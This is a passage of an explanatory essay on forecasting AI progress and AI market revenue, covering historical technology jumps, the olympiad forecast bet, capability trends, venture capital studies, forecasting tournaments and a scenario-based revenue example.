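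New ideas sometimes continue a trend rather than change it. Another participant cited the chip designer Jim Keller, who described decades of steady improvement in computer chips as a series of separate techniques. Each worked for a while and then reached its limits, and engineers had to find another to keep the trend going.

### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for historical jumps in nearly 40 technological trends, such as ship size and explosive power. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020) compared new records with earlier progress. Ten events clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century's worth of earlier progress, and another 53 caused smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps, and slightly more than half contained a jump of some kind.

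These shares are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested they might contain a jump. Large jumps are still too common to dismiss.

Jumps also happen in fields where many people work. The ten events included the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, all expensive projects. A single builder can cause a jump by putting far more money into one object than anyone has before. AI companies do something similar when they train a model with much more computing power than any earlier model.

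The evidence fits Christiano's view better if the measure has to be one that customers care about. AI Impacts found that the atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power per kilogram. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost was weak. An investor could also have correctly predicted the jump made by the *Great Eastern* or by the first transatlantic telegraph cable, another of the ten events, and still lost everything. The ship was by far the largest yet built but lost money as a passenger liner, and the cable failed within weeks in 1858.

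### The olympiad forecast

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they clearly disagreed about how likely an AI system was to be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano first put the chance at less than 4 per cent. He then looked through ten past contests, decided that two seemed possible for a machine and four more were "tough but possible", and raised his estimate to 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 16 per cent.

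In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but not by much. He gave the event a 16 per cent chance, only twice Christiano's 8 per cent. If they had given these same probabilities to eight independent events and only this one had happened, the seven failures would have almost cancelled the success, leaving odds of 1.06 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem by 2025, with the problem chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and none did.

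The result is also weak evidence about jumps in well-funded fields. Christiano pointed out in 2021 that few people had invested in automated mathematics, so a company could use many times more computing power and find plenty of easy improvements. His theory allows fast progress in fields with little investment, as happened with Go, though he thought this result unlikely.

The progress was not clearly a jump, either. An OpenAI system had solved two olympiad problems by early 2022, and DeepMind's systems came within one point of gold in 2024, though they took up to three days on some problems. Anyone who followed those results had a year's warning. The winning systems in 2025 were versions of general language models, on which companies had spent billions for other reasons. Investment in one domain can therefore cause surprisingly fast progress in another that looks neglected.

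### Progress at the frontier

General AI models are a better test of Christiano's claim because so many companies now compete to build them. Epoch AI's index of general capability combines many tests into one score. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate, the best score would reach about 166 in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, less than a month ahead of the trend.

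Epoch AI also found that the best score had been rising about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. A forecast that extended the older trend from that date would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, more than a year of progress at the new rate. This looks more like Kosoy's change of speed than a single jump, but it would have misled a forecaster just as badly.

Competition may help the record rise steadily. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 in November 2025, and Astra had put OpenAI back in front by September 2026, so the lead changed hands at least twice in 13 months. When several companies are this close, a breakthrough at one raises the record only by as much as it beats the others. A failure at one company doesn't necessarily delay the record at all.

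An index that combines many tests will look smoother than most of the individual tests. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set between those dates. A score can rise this much without a jump in ability, because a slight improvement can be enough for a system to solve most of a group of similar problems that it mostly failed before.

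Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society when it goes from 66 to 200. A company that sells AI for one domain may likewise see years of steady improvement with few customers, then a rush of them once the system is good enough. Its investors need to know how good the system must be to attract those customers, as well as how fast it is improving.

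### How much progress extra money buys

Investment in AI has grown sharply, as Christiano expected. In 2021 he guessed that companies were spending about $10 billion a year on AI research. Yudkowsky thought that regulation would keep AI's profits too low to attract trillions of dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone spent or planned to spend about $1.1 trillion on capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026, though not all of it was for AI, and much of the equipment is used to serve customers rather than for research.

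AI progress may grow more slowly than investment. Economists often assume that research output is proportional to spending raised to some power below one, partly because teams duplicate one another's work. Ten times the spending would then produce about five times the output if the power is 0.7, or about three times if it is 0.5. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the right one for AI.

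In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model of how quickly AI might go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it. A critic argued that AI research would be unusually inefficient at turning money into progress. Because AI is so lucrative and important to national security, many companies and countries would pursue the same goal in secret and duplicate one another's work. The hype would also attract investors who know little about AI, and self-declared experts who would make good advice harder to find.

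Another participant replied that other research sectors have the same faults. Many have secretive companies in several countries, and he thought investors who don't understand the technology were the norm. This is a good answer, because the records of other technologies already include the waste these faults cause. A forecaster who starts from those records should deduct more for waste only if AI is more wasteful than usual.

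The critic accepted that duplication and secrecy were not unique to AI but argued that a boom draws in more inexperienced investors. The other participant agreed that AI was attracting more hype than computer chips, batteries or solar panels. He also agreed that its research money would probably be spent less well as a result, but doubted that this would change the model's conclusions much. Neither measured the waste, so how much to deduct for it remains a guess.

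When teams duplicate work, one team's failure is at least less likely to hold up the whole field. But inexperienced investors could make progress less smooth if they all copy one another. When most investment goes to the fashionable approach, a better one can remain as neglected as Go once was, even in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

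## How wide a range of outcomes to forecast

When many companies work on the same problem, it becomes easier to predict when one of them will solve it. But the large prize that attracted them makes it harder to predict how much they will gain or lose together. News that many companies are working on a problem may therefore justify a narrower range for when a product will arrive and a wider range for its suppliers' combined profit.

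### When the first company succeeds

Suppose a hypothetical company trying to build a driverless lorry needs 20 years on average, and its chance of success in the coming year stays the same however long it has been trying. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the standard deviation is also 20 years. There is a 90 per cent chance that the wait will be between one year and 60.

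If ten companies try independently, the first success comes after two years on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The 90 per cent range runs from about five weeks to six years. Five weeks is too short because the model ignores the time it takes to build anything. If every company needed three years of engineering before it had any chance of success, the average wait for the first success would be five years, but the standard deviation would still be two.

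It is a more serious problem that real attempts are rarely independent. Companies in one domain often buy the same chips and use similar methods, and they have to obey the same laws. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an obstacle that blocks all of them, such as a common road situation that no current method can handle. With n companies, the chance that none succeeds within ten years is

0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−n/2)

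| Companies trying | Chance that none succeeds in ten years | Chance of a shared obstacle if none has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 41% |
| 2 | 56% | 54% |
| 5 | 36% | 84% |
| 10 | 30% | 98% |
| 100 | 30% | Almost 100% |

Going from one company to ten cuts the chance of failure from 72 to 30 per cent, but adding another 90 makes almost no difference. At that point, anyone who wants driverless lorries sooner would probably do better to pay for research on the obstacle than for another attempt to build the whole lorry.

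The last column shows how much a forecaster can learn from a lack of success. One company that has failed for ten years may just have been unlucky, but if ten companies have all failed, something is almost certainly blocking them. The forecaster should then stop expecting a success within the next two years.

Even an obstacle that eventually disappears limits how precise the forecast can be. If it would delay every company for exactly 30 years, the standard deviation of the wait falls from 24 years with one company to 14 with ten, and barely falls further as more companies are added.

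Driverless cars seem closer to this case than to ten independent attempts. Argo AI, Apple and Cruise all gave up between 2022 and 2024, which suggests they faced some of the same difficulties. Waymo's taxis are useful despite these difficulties, so the difficulties may only prevent cars that can drive anywhere.

### How much the suppliers gain or lose together

In the earlier free-entry example, 20 companies each pay $1 billion to compete for a $100 billion prize, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the domain works. If it doesn't work, they lose $20 billion together. If it does, they gain $80 billion after subtracting what they all spent. The average is zero, and the standard deviation is

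√(0.8 × 20² + 0.2 × 80²) = $40 billion

If the prize doubles, 40 companies enter, and together they either lose $40 billion or gain $160 billion. The average is still zero, but the standard deviation is now $80 billion. So if nothing keeps new companies out, a forecaster who learns that a market is twice as large as people thought should expect larger gains or losses, but not a higher average profit.

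If V is the prize and q is the chance that the domain works, the standard deviation of the companies' combined profit is V × √(q(1 − q)), however many companies compete and whatever they spend. In the earlier case where only five companies can get enough chips, they together lose $5 billion or gain $95 billion. The standard deviation is still $40 billion, but the average is a gain of $15 billion.

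Doubling the prize doesn't make the sector riskier per dollar. Someone who spreads $1 billion evenly over all the companies loses everything four times in five and otherwise gains $4 billion, whether the prize is $100 billion or $200 billion. The total invested matters more to lenders, chip suppliers and governments, because they have to deal with the consequences if $40 billion is lost instead of $20 billion.

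Two sectors can also have the same mean and standard deviation but very different skew. In another earlier example, 80 companies each tried a different approach with a 2 per cent chance of working, so there was about an 80 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Suppose that together they gain $20 billion if at least one succeeds and lose $80 billion if none does. The mean is again about zero and the standard deviation about $40 billion, the same as for a sector that usually loses $20 billion and occasionally gains $80 billion. A forecast should therefore state the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

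### A few companies earn most of the returns

Returns on individual start-ups are very lopsided. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) used data on US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent lost money for their investors. The 6 per cent that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the total gross return.

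Many of the exit values were missing, so the researchers assumed that acquisitions with no reported price had returned 1.5 times their cost, and that companies with no new funding for three years had returned a quarter of their cost. They found similar results with a wide range of other assumptions. They cite an earlier study of eleven venture capital firms that found an even more uneven pattern, with 8 per cent of investments producing about 60 per cent of the gross return.

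Experienced investors seem to be poor at predicting which of their investments will be big successes. Kerr and colleagues obtained the records of a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over about a decade. Its partners had scored each start-up when they first invested. These scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns, so they explained about 1 per cent of the variation in returns. The investments that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed.

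The partners may still have been good at rejecting bad companies, since they scored only those they had decided to back. But the result does suggest that a forecaster who has narrowed a domain down to ten plausible start-ups should give each fairly similar odds. In 1999, for example, the venture capital firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google, and its stake was worth more than $4 billion by 2005. A partner at another leading firm, Bessemer, had declined even to meet the founders.

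### What a funding boom does to start-ups

Investors may fund worse companies during a boom, as people often assume, or they may take bigger risks. If the companies are worse, those first funded in a boom should fail more often, and the survivors should be worth no more than usual. If investors are taking bigger risks, there should be more failures but also bigger successes.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this by following 12,285 US start-ups, first funded between 1985 and 2004, until the end of 2010. They compared quarters in which investors funded many new start-ups with quarters in which they funded fewer.

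| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value when going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the first three years, among those that went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |

These averages partly reflect the internet boom, when share prices were high, so the researchers also compared companies that went public in the same year, and took account of their industry, age, revenue and funding. Being first funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile of funding activity) rather than a fairly quiet one (the 25th) raised a start-up's chance of failure from 20 to 35 per cent. It also raised the value of start-ups that went public by about $54 million. When the researchers left out start-ups first funded between 1998 and 2000, the effect on failure shrank by more than half but was still statistically significant,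 and the effect on value hardly changed.

Booms may happen when risky new technologies appear, and the extra money may have no effect of its own. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and universities often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so venture capital tends to receive more money when buyout funds do, even if start-ups have no better ideas than before. The increases in venture funding that followed increases in buyout fundraising had even stronger effects on both failure and success. This is good evidence that money itself changes what investors choose, unless something that helps buyout funds, such as a strong economy, also makes start-ups riskier up to two years later.

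The same investors took bigger risks in busy periods, so newcomers were not the only cause. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT's business school that in these periods investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, as well as some ideas that are more radical. But only experienced investors had clearly bigger successes in busy periods. Judging from the results, less experienced investors may have lost more on the extra failures than they earned on the successes, though the researchers lacked the data to calculate this properly.

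For a single AI start-up that gets its first funding in a boom, a forecaster should therefore raise estimates of both its chance of failure and its value if it succeeds. The study is less informative about whole domains, because thirty failed start-ups may have been trying to build the same product as one that succeeded. In that case, the domain succeeded even though nearly all the companies in it failed.

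### What cheaper trials do

Investors may also take more long shots because testing a business idea has become cheaper. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet. Until then, a start-up with an online product had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone would use the product. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studied 8,961 start-ups that got their first funding between 2002 and 2010. It compared industries that could benefit from Amazon's service, such as software and online retail, with industries that mostly could not, such as drugs and semiconductors.

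Their model explains why investors back more long shots when trials become cheaper. Suppose a company that passes its trial needs a further $10 million, and then has a 40 per cent chance of being worth $100 million. Passing the trial is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = $30 million. A $4 million trial is therefore worth paying for only if its chance of success is above 4/30, or about 13 per cent. For a $2 million trial, the threshold is about 7 per cent.

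A start-up with a 10 per cent chance of passing its trial can now get funding. It is worth $3 million when the investor pays for the trial and $30 million if it passes, a tenfold increase. The value of a start-up with a 20 per cent chance would rise only fivefold, from $6 million to $30 million. Long shots should therefore fail more often but gain more value when they succeed, whereas companies with worse products would just fail or sell for less.

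The evidence mostly fits the model. Relative to other industries, first investments in the industries that benefited became about 20 per cent smaller. The number of start-ups in those industries getting their first funding each year nearly doubled, from about 375 to more than 700, while in the other industries it rose from about 350 to 450. The new start-ups had younger founders and were more likely to fail. But among those that raised a second round, the increase in value since the first round was 15 to 20 per cent larger than before, again relative to other industries.

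The results were much the same when Ewens and his co-authors left out 2009, the first full year of the financial crisis, or companies connected with mobile apps, though some other change in 2006 might have affected them. Surviving companies had raised no less in total after three years, which suggests that Amazon's service made the first trial cheaper but not the whole business.

Renting a general AI model may have a similar effect today. A start-up can test an invoice checker without training its own model, so investors can afford to back ideas with a very small chance of success. A forecaster should expect many failures and a few large successes in domains where early tests are this cheap. The effect is much weaker for driverless lorries, because even a first convincing trial is expensive.

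### How well people have forecast AI spending and revenue

Past forecasts can show whether people's ranges have been wide enough. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts spent four months predicting risks to humanity and related trends. Participants forecast how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median forecasts for 2024 were $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts.

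Both median forecasts were too low. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, cost about $170 million, nearly five times the superforecasters' median and almost three times the experts'.

Hadshar, who analysed the forecasts with the institute, also calculated the annual growth in spending they implied between 2024 and 2050. The range was 6.4 to 11 per cent for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5 per cent for experts. Epoch AI, which mostly extended past trends, used a range of 34 to 91 per cent. Over five years, growth of 11 per cent a year multiplies spending by 1.7, while 34 per cent multiplies it by 4.3 and 91 per cent by about 25.

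The superforecasters' range for growth looks far too narrow, partly because of how it was calculated. The low rate is the annual growth needed to get from their low forecast for 2024 to their low forecast for 2050, and the high rate is calculated the same way from their high forecasts. For example, a forecaster might expect between $10 million and $100 million in 2024 and between $100 million and $1 billion in 2050. Both ends grow tenfold, or about 9 per cent a year, so this method gives a range with no width even though the forecaster is very unsure about 2050.

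The comparison with Epoch AI is also unfair over such a long period. If spending started at $60 million and grew by 91 per cent a year for 26 years, one experiment would cost more than ten times the world's current yearly output. Growth has to slow at some point, so the superforecasters may still be closer to the average rate up to 2050.

The forecasters' reasons were sensible at the time. Some pointed out that training costs had seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years, and that Meta and Google were cutting costs. Others expected a shortage of data or thought that cheaper computing would offset the demand for larger models. A few mentioned that rich companies were competing hard to sell AI, which turned out to matter more. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

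Later forecasters knew about ChatGPT but still underestimated revenue. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), 421 people answered a survey between November 2024 and January 2025. One question was about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports.

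Part of the error came from old data. The survey listed the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI was from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median answer was 3.4 times the figure in the survey. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

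Half of these forecasters expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not sceptics about AI. They forecast test scores much more accurately than revenue. They expected AI to score 40 per cent on the FrontierMath problems, and it scored 40.7 per cent. They were further off on a test of cybersecurity skills, where they expected 62 per cent and it scored 82. The comparison slightly favours the test-score forecasts, because a score can't go above 100 per cent and revenue has no such limit. It still suggests that AI's abilities are easier to predict than how much customers will pay for them.

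The median doesn't show whether people's ranges were too narrow. In February 2025, nine people gave full ranges for the same total on the forecasting website Metaculus, in answer to *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). Their combined forecast had a median of $18.2 billion and gave a 25 per cent chance to anything above $26.2 billion. The outcome was above $26.2 billion, which should happen one time in four even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Nine people and one outcome are far too few to judge their calibration.

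Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had predicted about $17 billion. For December 2026, she gave a median of $110 billion for the three companies, with a 20 per cent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance of more than $300 billion. The run rates that Axios and Reuters reported for OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026 already add up to about $135 billion, without xAI. If those reports are right, her median was probably too low again, but the outcome will fall within her range unless revenue changes very suddenly.

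Forecasters have overestimated AI revenue as well as underestimated it. GM's forecast for Cruise and OC&C's forecast for voice shopping were far too high. Forecasting revenue for one domain is harder than forecasting total AI revenue because it also requires predicting which kind of AI customers will buy. Past errors are therefore a better reason to widen the forecast for a single domain in both directions than to raise it.

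How much to widen the range depends on whether forecasters repeat their errors. The survey's median was too low by a factor of 1.9 after about a year. If errors of that size were typical and each year's error were independent of the last, forecasts would typically be off by a factor of about 4 after five years. If forecasters made the same error every year, the factor would be about 25. One year is not enough to estimate the typical error, but a five-year revenue forecast that allows for only 30 per cent either way is almost certainly too narrow.

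### A forecast in three scenarios

Forecasting each case separately helps when a domain might fail, become an ordinary competitive business or make one supplier enormously rich. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict 2032 revenue from AI that handles insurance claims. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Average revenue | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
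| The product fails | 40% | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| It succeeds and many suppliers compete | 40% | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| It succeeds and one supplier dominates | 20% | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| All scenarios | 100% | | $24.2 billion |

The mean is $24.2 billion, but revenue is unlikely to be close to that in any of the scenarios. The median is in the second scenario. If the scenarios don't overlap, 40 per cent of outcomes are below the second scenario, so the median is the revenue that a quarter of the second scenario's outcomes fall below. If that is $6 billion, revenue is as likely to be above $6 billion as below it, even though the mean is about four times as high.

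The mean is useful to someone who can invest in dozens of such domains, while the median is more useful to an insurer who wants to know what will probably happen. Anyone who quotes only one should say which. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would run from less than $1 billion to roughly $100 billion. That range is accurate, but it doesn't show that revenue of $40 billion is less likely than either $5 billion or $100 billion.

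More than 80 per cent of the mean comes from the scenario with a dominant supplier. Moving five percentage points of probability from failure to that scenario raises the mean by $5 billion, or about a fifth. The forecaster should therefore spend most of their time on why one company might dominate, for example because it controls the insurers' records, and on whether $100 billion is plausible. If insurers worldwide spend less than that on handling claims, the forecaster needs a very good explanation for the figure.

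The forecaster also has to convert revenue into profit. Suppose suppliers spend a total of $20 billion on development. By the date of the forecast, they have earned nothing above their running costs in the first scenario, $15 billion in the second and $200 billion in the third. They therefore lose $20 billion, lose $5 billion or gain $180 billion, for an expected gain of $26 billion. The domain has only a 20 per cent chance of being profitable, even though the product has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding.

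### When funding surges or collapses

A surge in funding can be evidence that a domain will succeed, because some investors may have tested the product or seen private sales figures. The forecaster also has to consider that the funding can change the outcome, because it pays for more research and more competitors.

Suppose that funding surges in 50 per cent of domains that later succeed and in 30 per cent of those that fail. Before the news, the chance of success in the insurance example is 60 per cent. After it, the chance is

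(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.71

The surge also brings in rivals, so one supplier is less likely to dominate. Before the news, a third of successes had a dominant supplier. If that share falls to a fifth, the chance of a dominant supplier falls from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. Mean revenue then falls from $24.2 billion to $20.1 billion, even though the product is more likely to succeed.

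A collapse in funding can lower the chance of success while barely changing mean revenue. Suppose funding collapses in 20 per cent of domains that succeed and 40 per cent of those that fail. After a collapse, the chance of success falls to 43 per cent. But if many rivals go bankrupt, the survivors each have a larger share of the market. If half of the successes now have a dominant supplier, mean revenue is $23.9 billion, almost the same as before the collapse.

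| | Fails | Many suppliers compete | One supplier dominates | Mean revenue | Scenario with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 40% | 40% | 20% | $24.2 billion | Competition |
| After a surge | 29% | 57% | 14% | $20.1 billion | Competition |
| After a collapse | 57% | 21% | 21% | $23.9 billion | Failure |

The median changes much more than the mean after the collapse, dropping from several billion dollars to less than $1 billion. These results depend on the invented shares. If a surge didn't affect the chance that one supplier would dominate a successful market, mean revenue would rise to $28.7 billion. Good news about funding can therefore raise or lower the forecast, depending on the forecaster's view of competition.

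It also matters why the funding changed. If investors stop funding insurance software because insurers cancelled their trials, that is strong evidence of failure. If higher interest rates cut funding for every kind of start-up, that is hardly evidence about insurance, though it may still delay the product and reduce the number of rivals. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups that got their first money in quiet periods failed less often, which is a reason not to be too pessimistic when funding falls for all start-ups.

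### Counting the same optimism twice

Forecasters can easily count one piece of good news more than once. If an insurance company publishes an impressive trial, and such a trial is twice as likely in a domain that will succeed as in one that will fail, the chance of success rises from 60 to 75 per cent. A month later funding surges. If the forecaster applies the same percentages for a surge as before, the chance rises to 83 per cent. But if the investors knew only about the published trial, their money is not new evidence, and the forecast should stay at 75 per cent. The forecaster should ask how much more likely the surge was in a domain that will succeed than in one that will fail, given that everyone had already seen the trial.

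The number of investors can be misleading for the same reason. Twenty funds that each tested the software on real claims provide far more evidence than twenty that copied the first investor. A high valuation from the same funding round is not separate evidence either.

A forecaster can also count the effect of money on research twice. Suppose the 50 and 30 per cent figures came from a study of past domains. Some of those domains succeeded partly because the surge paid for better research, so the figures already include that benefit. Adding a few points because suppliers can now afford more engineers would count it again. Lowering the share of successes with a dominant supplier is a separate adjustment, because the figures measure only whether domains succeeded, not how much competition they had.

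Early revenue needs the most careful interpretation because some of it may also be investors' money. If a domain's suppliers earn $5 billion a year, but $2 billion of that comes from start-ups that pay with venture capital, only the other $3 billion is good evidence of lasting demand. The $2 billion partly reflects the funding surge and could disappear in the same month as the funding.
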